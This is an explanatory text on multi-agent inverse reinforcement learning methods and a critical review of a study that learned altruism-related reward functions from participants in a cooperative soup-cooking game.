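Modelling both players at once requires an assumption about how their choices fit together. Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive what happens when the maximum entropy argument runs over the joint play of all players, matching each one's feature totals:

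P(ζ) ∝ exp(w₁·f₁(ζ) + w₂·f₂(ζ) + …)

Here the model adds the players' rewards together, so it describes a team that pursues the sum. Inga and colleagues use it for cooperative games and give separate methods for players who each pursue their own reward. The choice matters a great deal for studying altruism. For two selfish chefs in the invented kitchen, with κ = 1, the joint formula predicts that the first passes the onion 92% of the time, because passing raises the total by 2.5 points. If the first chef considers only their own loss, they pass it 8% of the time. A researcher who fitted the joint formula to a pair that shares 16% of the time would conclude that an onion is worth 0.84 points to the partner, when it is actually worth 5.

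*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) sets out five versions of the two-player inference problem that differ only in how they assume the players behave. One version assumes that the players maximise their combined reward. Another assumes that they play a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's policy is a best response to the other's. This allows the players to have separate aims but assumes they make no mistakes, so a single mistake in the recordings can rule out the correct reward.

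### Quantal response equilibrium

A *quantal response equilibrium* keeps separate aims and allows mistakes. Each player favours better actions without always choosing the best, given how the others play. In its usual form, player i's policy is

πᵢ(a | s) = exp(κ Q̄ᵢ(s, a)) / Σ exp(κ Q̄ᵢ(s, a′)).

Here Q̄ᵢ(s, a) is player i's expected return after taking action a in state s, averaged over the other players' possible actions. At κ = 0 players choose at random, and as κ grows they approach a Nash equilibrium. Each player's Q̄ depends on the other players' policies, so an equilibrium is a set of policies that satisfies all the players' equations together.

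In the invented kitchen, let the first chef have λ = 0.8 and the second be selfish. The second chef may walk to the bridge, which gains 5 points if an onion is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Write p for the probability that the first chef passes an onion and q for the probability that the second comes to collect one. Going to the bridge is worth 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2 points to the second chef. Passing costs the first chef 2.5 points. If the partner comes, it also turns the partner's loss of 2 into a gain of 5, which is worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 to the first chef. So

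p = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(5.6q − 2.5)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(7p − 2))).

For κ = 0.5, applying the two formulas in turn from any starting guess converges to p = 0.75 and q = 0.83.

Villin and Dimitrakakis treat this equilibrium as unique for a given set of rewards. That is true of the example at κ = 0.5, but at κ = 2 there is more than one solution. In one, the first chef passes and the second collects nearly every time. In another, the first passes less than 1% of the time and the second checks the bridge 2% of the time, because neither expects the other to cooperate. Recordings of play from the second solution would make a chef with λ = 0.8 look selfish. Researchers can guard against this by starting the calculation from several guesses and checking whether it always reaches the same solution.

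### Learning rewards by playing the game

For a large game, computing an equilibrium for every candidate reward takes too long. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace this calculation with neural networks trained against each other. They also use a slightly different equilibrium, in which players take turns revising their actions, each responding noisily to the others' current actions. This lets them multiply the probabilities of each player's recorded action given the others' recorded actions, instead of computing the probability of the joint action.

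Each player has a policy network q(a | s) and a second network f, which together form a classifier:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q(a | s))

D is the estimated probability that an action came from the recordings rather than the policy. In each round of training, the current policies play the game, the program adjusts f to distinguish their actions from the recorded ones, and the policies learn by reinforcement learning with f − log q as their reward. This reward encourages actions with a high D.

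The two-option case shows why this produces a reward. If people share an onion 16% of the time and the untrained policy shares 50% of the time, the best classifier assigns a probability of 0.16/(0.16 + 0.50) = 0.24 that a choice to share came from a human. That requires exp(f) = 0.16 for sharing. For cooking, exp(f) = 0.84. The difference in f is ln(0.16/0.84) = −1.66, which matches the direct calculation.

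In longer games, f mixes the reward for an action with the value of the position it leads to. Yu and colleagues therefore split it up:

f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms absorb the value of being in a given position, leaving g as the reward. The method needs a working copy of the game in which the policies can play many rounds, but it doesn't need the transition rules as formulas. Yu and colleagues tested it in three simulated tasks, with 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each from agents trained on known rewards. In the competitive task, the learned rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones. A related method that imitates without separating out a reward reached 0.45.

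Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, do without the classifier. Their method, multi-agent marginal Q-learning (MAMQL), learns Q̄ᵢ(s, a) for each player directly. If passing an onion is worth 5 when the partner is ready and 1 when the partner is busy, and the partner is ready 60% of the time, its averaged value is 3.4. The policy follows from Q̄ᵢ by the quantal response formula, and the reward follows by subtraction, since an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

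R̄ᵢ(s, a) = Q̄ᵢ(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the next state)

Training raises the rewards implied for recorded actions while keeping the values of states the current policies reach low. Each implied reward is an average over the partner's actions, so a separate network learns a reward for each combination of the players' actions and is trained to match that average.

MAMQL works with a fixed list of actions and, like the adversarial method, requires extra rounds of play during training. Haynam and colleagues describe a version that uses recordings alone but found it performed worse. In one of their test games, set in a soup kitchen, the chefs share a score, so their play doesn't reveal any concern one has for the other.

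### Inferring a range of rewards

The methods above each return one reward function, even when others fit nearly as well. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine the evidence from a player's actions with a prior, a statement of which rewards were plausible beforehand, and obtain a probability for every reward function:

P(R | recordings) ∝ P(R) × P(recordings | R)

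In the two-option case, a researcher might use a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the difference in reward between sharing and cooking. After 16 shares in 100 recordings, the most probable difference is −1.55, closer to zero than the −1.66 estimated without the prior. After 4 shares in 25, the same proportion, it is −1.31, because the prior has more influence when there are fewer recordings. The spread of the resulting distribution shows how uncertain the difference remains.

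The second factor requires a model of how rewards lead to actions. Early Bayesian IRL used a model in which the probability of an action depends on the return if the player acts perfectly afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this model can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose a driver can take three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. The model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, whereas the maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

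Villin and Dimitrakakis extend the Bayesian approach to several players and infer intrinsic rewards and altruism weights together. Their first method computes a quantal response equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards, and gives the candidate a higher probability the better that equilibrium predicts the recorded play. The precision is also unknown, so they average over its possible values. Computing an equilibrium for every candidate is slow, and the method assumes that the players were in equilibrium.

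Their second method reverses the order by first drawing many policies that could have produced the recordings, without considering rewards. It then gives each candidate reward a weight of exp(−c × gap), where the gap measures how far a policy is from a good but noisy response to the other players, and c sets how strongly to penalise that distance. Players can therefore deviate somewhat from such responses without ruling out the correct reward. For the prior, Villin and Dimitrakakis centre intrinsic rewards on zero and treat all altruism weights within a range as equally likely.

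Both methods need the transition rules and a game small enough to handle state by state. The test kitchen has 3,420 states, and even at that size the first method was left out because it took too much computation. Gleave and Toyer likewise describe Bayesian IRL as hard to scale beyond small, simple environments.

### Fitting from recordings alone

A researcher with recordings from a commercial game or a laboratory may have no copy of the game to run. Even with a copy, someone would have to supply the other players. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, present a method that uses only a fixed set of recordings. It assigns reward to the state in which an action leaves the players:

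rᵢ(s′) = Φ(s′)·wᵢ

A neural network learns the features Φ, which all players share, and each player has their own weights wᵢ. For example, a chef who values the partner's onions and one who doesn't would weight the same feature differently.

The method then learns *successor features*, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature after a player's action, averaged over what the others do. Suppose Φ contains a feature that equals 1 when the partner picks up an onion. If the partner has a 60% chance of doing so on the fourth step after a chef passes one, and γ is 0.95, the successor feature for passing is 0.6 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.51. Multiplying the successor features by wᵢ gives the action's value to that player.

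Training has two goals. The first is that the action a player took should have a higher value than alternatives drawn at random from other moments in the recordings. The second is consistency over time, meaning that the successor features of an action should equal the features of the next recorded state plus the discounted successor features of the next recorded action. The method needs no model of the partner or the game, because the recorded next step already includes the effects of both. However, it assumes that each player's expectations of the others match how the others actually behaved, which is doubtful in early rounds between strangers.

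In three simulated games with known rewards, the correlation between learned and true rewards on unseen play ranged from 0.56 to 0.94. Zhang and colleagues also fitted reward functions to the behaviour of five pairs of mice that had to go to the same place to get a reward. For the mice that usually followed, the learned reward rose sharply close to their partner, while for the leaders it depended mainly on location. The researchers limited the reward function to positions and distance because too many explanations would otherwise have fitted. They warn that estimates for situations absent from the recordings depend mostly on the form of the network.

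| Method | What it needs besides recordings | Plays new rounds while fitting | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziebart and colleagues; Wulfmeier and colleagues | Transition rules, with the partner's policy built in | No | Fixed list |
| Yu and colleagues | A running copy of the game | Yes | Fixed list or continuous |
| Haynam and colleagues | A running copy of the game | Yes, in the better version | Fixed list |
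| Villin and Dimitrakakis | Transition rules, a prior and a small game | No | Fixed list |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing further | No | Fixed list or continuous |

### Checking a fit

A fitted model should predict play that was not used to fit it. Researchers set some recordings aside, fit the reward to the rest, and compute the average log probability the model assigns to the held-out play. If the aim is to predict new people, each player's rounds should all be on the same side of the split. Otherwise the model can do well by learning the habits of players who appear on both sides.

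Such a score should be compared with a baseline. In the two-option case, guessing at even odds scores −0.69 per recording, and always predicting the overall rate of 16% scores −0.44. If the partner called for help in half the recordings, and 15 of the 50 chefs who heard a call shared, compared with 1 of the 50 who heard none, a model that takes the call into account scores −0.35. A reward function with many features that scores only −0.44 on new players predicts their choices no better than the overall rate does.

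Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to a fifth of their usable taxi trips and tested it on the other 7,403. Its average log probability was −6.85, against −7.91 for the model from early Bayesian IRL, so it made a typical trip nearly three times as probable. The models' single best guesses at the route differed little, with 78.8% of the distance correct against 77.3%. The probabilities are more useful for rare behaviour such as sharing, because a model whose best guess is always "cook" is right in 84% of the recordings, but its guesses don't predict who shares or when.

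Comparing predicted visit counts with recorded ones shows where a model goes wrong. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting makes the expected feature totals equal the recorded ones, so their agreement on the training data is guaranteed and is little evidence that the model is right. The useful comparisons are on new recordings or on quantities that were not features. In the example with calls, a model without a feature for calls matches the total of 16 shares, but it predicts 8 after a call and 8 without one, while people shared 15 times after a call and once without one.

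Behavioural cloning is hard to beat in the game where the recordings were made. In the two-option case a clone also predicts 16%, and no reward function can improve on that. Villin and Dimitrakakis compared the approaches on a harder task in their simulated kitchen, where the agents had to show degrees of altruism absent from the demonstrations. They measured how far each agent's policy was from that of an agent trained on the true rewards. Inferring a reward sometimes did worse than cloning, even though this kind of task is supposed to favour inference. Their second Bayesian method had an error of 0.082, compared with 0.188 for cloning, but MAMQL had an error of 0.254, and the Bayesian method's error reached 0.340 when all its recordings came from one pair of chefs.

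Good imitation doesn't guarantee a correct reward either. In the game Gems, two agents can each collect private gems worth 1 point, or meet at a purple gem worth 6 to both. Zhang and colleagues used demonstrations in which half the gems collected were purple. Agents trained by MAMQL collected purple gems 51% of the time, close to the demonstrated rate, but the rewards it inferred had a correlation of only 0.14 with the true ones. Yu and colleagues' method inferred rewards with a slightly higher correlation, 0.23, although its agents never collected a purple gem.

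Researchers cannot check a reward fitted to human play against a true one, but they can first run the whole procedure on simulated players whose rewards they have chosen. This test should use the same game and as many recordings as they expect to collect from people. If the method cannot recover a simulated player's altruism weight of 0.5, its estimate for people in that game deserves little trust.

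## A complete example with 300 people in a soup-cooking game

Oliveira and colleagues recorded 300 adults playing the two-kitchen soup game, fitted reward functions to the recordings, and used those functions in new kitchens and in a task about giving away money. They wanted to find out whether an AI agent could learn a group's habits of helping by observing its members, so that nobody would have to write a single moral code for all cultures.

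All 300 players lived in the United States. Of these, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, which the researchers defined as being born in Latin America or having ancestors from there. The researchers expected the Latino players to give more because earlier studies had described Latino people in the US as more collectivist on average, putting more weight on the group's welfare, and White people as more individualist.

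### Three one-minute rounds

The researchers recruited players between November 2021 and September 2022 through Prolific, Positly and Amazon MTurk, three websites where people take part in paid studies. Before playing, each person had to show in a tutorial that they could move around, carry ingredients to the stove and deliver a soup. The tutorial did not require them to use the bridge, so some players who kept all their onions in the first round may not have understood what it was for.

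In round 1, every player ran the better kitchen, while a program ran the other one and called for help. In round 2, they swapped kitchens. The researchers randomly assigned half the players to a program that left onions on the bridge for them, and the other half to one that kept its onions. In round 3, the players returned to the better kitchen.

In the first round, White participants gave away an average of 0.14 onions for each soup they delivered, and Latino participants 0.24. If the two groups gave equally, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand samples. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95% interval for the gap of roughly 0.04 to 0.16 onions per soup.

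The groups overlapped a lot. Their standard deviations, 0.21 and 0.28, were larger than their averages. Since nobody can give fewer than zero onions, many players must have given little while a few gave a lot. In the study's preprint, Oliveira (2023) puts the gap between the averages at 0.40 standard deviations. If giving followed a bell curve, which it clearly doesn't, a random Latino participant would have given more than a random White participant about 61% of the time. Oliveira also found that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in giving.

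By round 3, the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Giving can't be compared in round 2, because the players were in the worse kitchen and the figure for that round is the number of onions they collected from the bridge. The evidence for a difference between the groups therefore comes from a single minute of play.

Players who received onions in round 2 roughly doubled their own giving between rounds 1 and 3, while those who received none gave about as much as before. The help itself is the likely cause, because the assignment was random and everyone had by then worked in the worse kitchen, so that experience alone can't explain the rise. Players who received help may have wanted to pass on the favour, followed an example, or just learned how the bridge worked.

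In the first round, the 300 players gave an average of about 0.18 onions per soup. One minute of being helped doubled giving, which is a larger change than the 0.10 difference between the two groups. The reward functions don't capture this effect because the researchers fitted them only to the first round.

### Women, men and the gap between the groups

The two groups also differed in gender, with women making up 77.9% of the White group and 51.8% of the Latino group. In a supplement, Oliveira and colleagues report that men gave more than women in round 1. They describe the difference both as "about 10%" and as double the difference between the cultural groups, so its size is unclear. If men gave 0.10 more onions per soup, the 26-point difference in the share of men would account for about 0.026 onions per soup of the gap between the groups. If they gave 0.20 more, it would account for about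 0.05, or half of the gap.

The researchers reply that the Latino participants still gave significantly more in an analysis that adjusted for age, gender and political orientation. This is a reasonable answer for the human result, but it doesn't cover the AI agents, because the researchers trained those on each group's recordings without any such adjustment. The Latino group had more than twice the proportion of men, so whatever the agent trained on its data learned about giving reflects gender as well.

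Politics may also have affected how much players gave. Among players who had received help, those on the left gave more in round 3 than those in the centre. The Latino group had more people on the left (54.6% against 42.6%) and about half as many in the centre. Oliveira and colleagues calculate that they would need 205 people in each political group to study this properly, but they had only 58 on the right.

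The flat fee of $2 for about ten minutes may also have affected the gap between the groups. Oliveira and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with pay for each soup, and acknowledge that the gap might change.

All players faced the same scripted partner in the first round, which makes the comparison between the groups fairer. But this partner kept repeating its request, and people who ignored it might still have helped a person who asked once. For these reasons, the gap describes these 300 people in this game and is a poor basis for claims about how generous Latino or White Americans are in general.

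### From 2,958 onions to four reward functions

To prepare the training data, the researchers cut the first-round recordings into short pieces called traces. Each trace starts when a player picks up an onion and ends when the player puts it on the bridge or in their own pot. Of the 2,958 traces, about ten per player, 476 (16%) ended at the bridge. The researchers then removed the moments when a player stood still, which took out idle time but also any time a player spent waiting at the bridge to see whether the partner would come.

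These counts fit poorly with the averages for giving. The other 2,482 onions went into pots, and at three onions per soup they could make at most 827 soups. The 476 gifts come to at least 0.58 onions per soup, more than twice the average of either group. This may be partly because an average of each player's own ratio differs from a ratio of totals, and because a player who gave onions but delivered no soup has no ratio. Oliveira and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. The discrepancy shows that the training data weight players differently from the human results. In the training data, a quick player who carried 15 onions counts three times as much as a slow one who carried five.

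The reward function takes 18 numbers as input:

| What the numbers describe | How many |
|---|---|
| The chef's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove | 6 |
| The direction the chef is facing | 4 |
| The chef's place on the shortest path to the stove while carrying an onion | 4 |
| Whether the chef has an onion | 1 |
| Whether there are onions in the pot | 1 |
| Whether there is an onion on the bridge | 1 |
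| Whether the other chef has an onion | 1 |

The researchers chose these features because they are informative for the task, and adjusted the list based on training results. The list leaves out the two scores, the clock and the call for help, although players could see all of them. The inferred reward therefore can't distinguish a player who gives only when asked from one who gives unprompted, or a player who gives only while ahead from one who always gives. It also can't account for the end of the round, when there is too little time left to turn an onion into soup and a player loses no points by giving it away.

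The researchers fitted four reward functions with the deep maximum entropy method of Wulfmeier and colleagues, using a neural network with 200 hidden units. Two came from the traces of Latino and White participants. The other two were reference points, one for a chef who shares every onion and one for a chef who shares none. The study is inconsistent about the data for these reference functions. In one place it describes them as human traces sorted by where the onion ended up, and in another as behaviour generated by an altruistic and a non-altruistic agent.

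Oliveira and colleagues then compared how much three of the features contributed to the learned rewards, scaled so that having onions in the pot was worth 1 for both groups. An onion on the bridge was worth 0.12 in the reward learned from White participants and 0.38 in the reward learned from Latino participants. The other chef having an onion was worth 0.08 and 0.27, respectively. Both values were higher for Latino participants, the group that actually gave more.

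The researchers see this readability as an advantage over large neural networks trained on text. A designer could check these values at intervals while an agent continues to learn, or after something has gone wrong. However, their reward function is also a neural network, though a small one, so the value of an onion on the bridge can depend on where the chef is standing. The researchers do not explain how they reduced this to a single number per feature.

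The way the researchers cut the recordings creates a further problem with the value for "the other chef has an onion". A trace ends when the player lets go of the onion, so it never includes the partner picking that onion up. Any onion the partner holds during a trace came from the partner's own store or from an earlier gift. The value of 0.27 therefore can't come from players steering towards the moment when their onion reaches the partner. It may partly reflect that generous players more often saw their partner carrying onions from earlier gifts. This matters because the same value later determines how much the agent gives away in the donation task.

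### What the Sharing Ratio measures

To compare the four reward functions, the researchers defined a *Sharing Ratio*. They took paths that end with sharing an onion and paths that end with cooking it, and computed the average reward per step along each:

average reward of a path = (1/n) × Σ norm(r(t))

Sharing Ratio = average reward of the sharing path / average reward of the cooking path

n is the number of steps, r(t) is the learned reward at step t, and "norm" rescales the rewards so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Oliveira and colleagues interpret a higher ratio as more altruistic behaviour by the agent. In the preprint, they report ratios of 0.43 for the non-altruistic reference, 0.45 for the agent trained on White participants, 0.65 for the agent trained on Latino participants and 0.78 for the fully altruistic reference.

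This formula compares the rewards that a function assigns to two kinds of path, so 0.65 doesn't mean that the agent shares 65% of its onions. All four values are below 1, so all four functions give the cooking path a higher average reward, including the function trained only on sharing. Under any of them, an agent that always took the path with the higher average would never share an onion.

According to the researchers, the reference agents don't score 0 and 1 because sharing and cooking have features in common, such as holding an onion and being near the onion store. Even a chef who never shares gets some reward on the way to the bridge, which accounts for the 0.43. This overlap also means that much of each ratio comes from features unrelated to the other player.

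Rescaling can also change the Sharing Ratio when the rewards for cooking and sharing stay the same. Suppose every step on the cooking path earns 10 and every step on the sharing path earns 6. If the lowest reward used in the rescaling is 2 and the highest is 10, cooking becomes 1 and sharing becomes (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5, so the Sharing Ratio is 0.5. If an unrelated situation has a reward of −10, that becomes the lowest reward, sharing becomes (6 + 10)/(10 + 10) = 0.8, and the ratio rises to 0.8. Cooking still earns 4 points more per step than sharing, but the agent now looks much more altruistic.

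The ratio also averages over steps, which leaves out much of the sacrifice that makes giving altruistic. If the walk to the bridge grows from four steps to eight and each step earns the same reward, the average stays the same even though the chef has spent twice as long on the gift.

The four values show that the fitted functions keep the order of the human data. The function fitted to the group that gave more assigns relatively more reward to sharing. The size of the differences is harder to interpret. White participants gave onions away, yet their function scores only 0.02 higher than the one for a chef who never shares. The researchers describe one fitted function per dataset, so it is also unclear how much the values would change if they retrained the networks from different starting points.

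Public accounts of the study went further than the paper. The University of Washington, where most of the research took place, wrote in its press release that the agent trained on Latino data "gave away more onions than the other agent." In Joseph's *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2025), Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist and one of the study's authors, also describes the agents trained on Latino and altruistic data as more generous. The paper doesn't report how many onions any agent gave. Its supplement shows one example path for each group's agent, in which the agent trained on Latino participants puts an onion on the bridge and the one trained on White participants cooks it. These examples show that each behaviour can occur, but not how often. The researchers could measure this by having each agent play a few hundred rounds with the scripted partner and counting the onions on the bridge,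 as they did for people.

### Six new kitchens

The researchers then applied the two groups' reward functions, without refitting them, to six kitchens in which they had moved the player, the onion store or the counters. They call this *first-order generalization*, meaning transfer to variations of the same task. The layouts differ in how many steps a chef needs to share an onion compared with cooking it. The table gives the Sharing Ratios from the preprint.

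| Kitchen | Steps to share, compared with cooking | Reward from White participants | Reward from Latino participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fewer | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Layout 1 | Fewer | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Layout 2 | Fewer | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Layout 3 | Fewer | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Layout 4 | More | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Layout 5 | About the same | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Layout 6 | More | 0.40 | 0.81 |

The function learned from Latino participants has the higher ratio in every kitchen. This is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because the same two functions produce all seven comparisons. If one function assigns more reward than the other to an onion on the bridge, it will tend to do so wherever the bridge is.

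Oliveira and colleagues say that both ratios are relatively high in the kitchens where sharing takes fewer steps. That is true of the White participants' function, but the other function breaks the pattern in layout 6. This is one of the hardest kitchens to share in, and sharing takes more steps there than cooking. Yet the ratio of 0.81 is the highest in the table, above even the 0.78 of the fully altruistic reference in the original kitchen. People usually help less when helping requires more sacrifice, as players of the Zurich Prosocial Game did, so the high ratio probably reflects something about the paths and the rescaling rather than altruism.

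The study describes people playing only in the original kitchen, so it provides no human behaviour in the new layouts for comparison. It is therefore unknown whether, or by how much, Latino and White participants would still have differed if the bridge had been further away. The researchers argue that a reward function transfers better than copied actions, but they did not train an agent to copy actions for comparison.

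### From onions to money

The last test is of *second-order generalization*, the researchers' term for using a learned reward in a task with little surface resemblance to the original. In their "keep or donate" task, an AI agent has 5 units of money and another agent has 2. At each of 100 steps, the AI agent either keeps its money or gives 1 unit away. Both agents have expenses of 1 unit with probability 0.8 and 2 units with probability 0.2. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the AI agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the other agent receives 2.

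The AI agent's salary averages 1.25 units per step, only slightly more than its average expenses of 1.2. It receives its first salary after six steps but pays at least 1 unit at every step, so it runs out of money before that even if it gives nothing away. The other agent is much worse off, with an average income of 0.25 units per step and the same expenses.

A reward function about onions has no value for money, so the researchers made the connection by hand. They treated "the other agent has an onion" as a case of "the other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource". They then carried over the learned values:

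| Agent | Value of the other agent having money | Value of having money itself |
|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 0 | 1 |
| Trained on White participants | 0.08 | 1 |
| Trained on Latino participants | 0.27 | 1 |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 1 |

Other translations would have been just as defensible. The list of 18 features includes "agent has onion", which matches "I have the resource" more closely than an onion already in the pot does. An onion on the bridge is much like a donation, because the chef has handed it over. Using that feature would have given values of 0.12 and 0.38. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they made the association by hand and that hand-made features can introduce bias. They would like future agents to learn features that apply across many tasks.

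The researchers also added a penalty of 1 point whenever the AI agent's balance falls to zero. They didn't learn this number from people, but it matters as much as the learned ones. The agent earns 1 point for having money, so when it runs out it loses that point plus the penalty, or 2 points in total. If the other agent runs out, the AI agent loses only 0.08 or 0.27 points. Relative to its own loss, its altruism weight is therefore half the number in the table, about 0.04 for one group's agent and 0.14 for the other's. Even the "fully altruistic" agent gives the other agent's running out of money half the weight it gives its own.

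### One decision to donate

Suppose the AI agent has 3 units and the other agent has 1. No salary is due, and any donation arrives before both agents pay their expenses. If the AI agent keeps its money, it will still have 1 or 2 units after this step, but the other agent will have nothing.

If the AI agent donates, the other agent has 2 units and will still have money after paying its expenses with probability 0.8. With w as the value of the other agent having money, the expected gain is 0.8w. The AI agent is left with 2 units, so an expense of 2, which has a probability of 0.2, would leave it with nothing. The expected loss is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Looking only at this step, donating is worthwhile if

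0.8w > 0.4, or w > 0.5.

The expected gain is 0.064 points for the agent trained on White participants and 0.216 for the one trained on Latino participants, so both keep their money. The fully altruistic agent has an expected gain of 0.8, so it donates.

With 8 units, the AI agent can't run out at this step, but it may still need the donated unit before the next salary. Let q be how much donating raises the probability that the agent will spend one step without money. The expected loss is then 2q, and donating is worthwhile if q is less than 0.4w. The agent trained on White participants will accept an added risk of about 3%, the one trained on Latino participants about 11%, and the fully altruistic agent 40%. The added risk falls as an agent's balance grows, so the fully altruistic agent starts donating at the lowest balance, followed by the agent trained on Latino participants and then the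 one trained on White participants.

The researchers' agents learned their policies over 100,000 practice episodes by Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. In 100 test episodes, the agent with the value of 0.27 donated more often than the one with 0.08. Both tended to give more when they had more money and when the other agent had run out. In the supplement, Oliveira and colleagues report the same ranking with episodes of 200 steps and with slightly higher or lower expenses.

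This ranking follows almost entirely from the two numbers. Let A be the expected reward an agent gets from its own balance, and B the expected time during which the other agent has money, discounted in the same way as the reward. Call the best policy for the value of 0.27 policy 1 and the best policy for 0.08 policy 2. Each is at least as good as the other under its own value:

A₁ + 0.27B₁ ≥ A₂ + 0.27B₂

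A₂ + 0.08B₂ ≥ A₁ + 0.08B₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives 0.19(B₁ − B₂) ≥ 0. An agent with the higher value must therefore keep the other agent in money for at least as long as an agent with the lower value does, and it can only do so by giving. The same would be true of any two values in that order, whether they were learned from recordings of people or chosen at random. The test shows that a learned number can drive decisions in a new task once someone has decided what it refers to, but not that the number is right for that task.

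For that, the researchers would need to know how people donate, but no participant played the donation task. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing whether Latino and White participants differ in the task as the agents do. If people behaved differently from the agents, they write, the AI would be "culturally misaligned." They cite one reason this could happen, Cronk's finding that Maasai men in East Africa played an economic game about trust differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. Helping was also only moderately correlated with giving money among players of the Zurich game, so someone who gives away onions in a game won't necessarily donate money.

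### Learning values as a child does

The study's broader argument comes from developmental psychology. Joseph reports that Meltzoff and his co-author Rodolfo Cortes Barragan had earlier found signs of altruism in children at 19 months, and that parents' beliefs and cultural background were important factors in its development. In a University of Washington press release, Meltzoff describes human values as more "caught" than "taught", because children watch how people around them share and care for others.

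Oliveira and colleagues connect this with brain research suggesting that the systems involved in learning from rewards also help people learn their society's norms. A child who sees others give, or gives things away, may come to value giving. IRL similarly infers values from behaviour. The researchers contrast it with AI systems trained on explicit moral judgments, such as survey answers about whom a self-driving car should save.

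The comparison with a child is loose. Children take part in the life around them, see how others react, and get corrected. The agents learned from a fixed set of recordings, already sorted by group and described by features that adults had chosen. The same procedure would work if the recordings were sorted another way. Since the men in this sample gave more than the women, an agent trained on the men's recordings would probably also be more generous than one trained on the women's. The agents learned the average of whatever recordings the researchers gave them, and we can't tell from the fitting whether culture, gender or something else produced that average.

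A group's average may also describe few of its members. Because the two groups overlapped so much, a designer who assigned each user an agent by ethnicity would choose the wrong one for many users. According to San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026), the researchers want such systems to respond to context and remain flexible without categorizing individuals or reinforcing stereotypes. The agents in the study could not adapt in this way, because each used a single fixed reward function for its whole group.

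Oliveira and colleagues also warn that an agent that learns from a community may learn its prejudices, as children do. They suggest filtering both what the agent learns from and what it does. Another danger they discuss is that someone could build agents that imitate people's cultural identities on a large scale to win their trust. They propose only further study and safeguards against this.

Oliveira and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, told the University of Washington that the approach should scale with more data and variety, and that a company could use it to adapt a model to a culture before releasing it there. The experiment covers one kind of helping, with one obvious way to do it, while real situations may have no clearly right answer. Oliveira and colleagues leave open how much data an agent would need to adjust to a new group, and which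 new features someone would have to add.

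## Separating concern for others from a player's own goals

A chef who keeps leaving onions on the bridge may care how well their partner does, or may just like passing onions. Both motives produce the same play while the partner wants onions. If the partner has no use for them, perhaps because their kitchen only makes tomato soup, a chef who cares about the partner stops passing onions, while one who just likes passing them continues.

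In the invented kitchen, the helper loses 2.5 points by passing an onion and the partner gains 5. Let e be what the chef enjoys about passing, measured in points. With a precision of 1, the log odds of passing are e − 2.5 + 5λ. If the chef passes half the time, the log odds are zero and e = 2.5 − 5λ, which many chefs satisfy:

| Chef | e | λ | Passes to a partner who wants onions | Passes to a partner with no use for them |
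|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes passing | 2.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Cares about the partner | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 8% |
| Loves passing, wishes the partner ill | 5 | −0.5 | 50% | 92% |

A few rounds with the tomato cook would help distinguish between these chefs, but more recordings with the same partner would not. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, all 300 players began with the same scripted partner, which always wanted onions. The fitted reward for placing an onion on the bridge could therefore reflect either concern for the partner or the player's own goal. An agent built on the wrong interpretation might keep giving people things they don't want.

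### Ambiguity with a single player

A reward function is *identifiable* if the recordings, even in unlimited number, could single it out. Rewards are usually not identifiable even when a player is alone in the kitchen. One reason is *potential-based shaping*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The player gains a state's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving, so over a round of T steps the additions cancel except for γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). A final state's potential is defined as zero, and the player cannot change the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the 1999 paper that introduced this result, also proves that any other added term can change the best policy in some game.

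The ambiguity remains when players choose noisily. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with a fixed starting point and fixed rules, such players' behaviour determines their reward only up to shaping and up to changes to the reward in situations they never reach.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless if all the candidate rewards lead to the same result in the intended use. This condition holds for an agent that takes over a chef's job in the same kitchen with the same partner, but not for one that will meet new partners.

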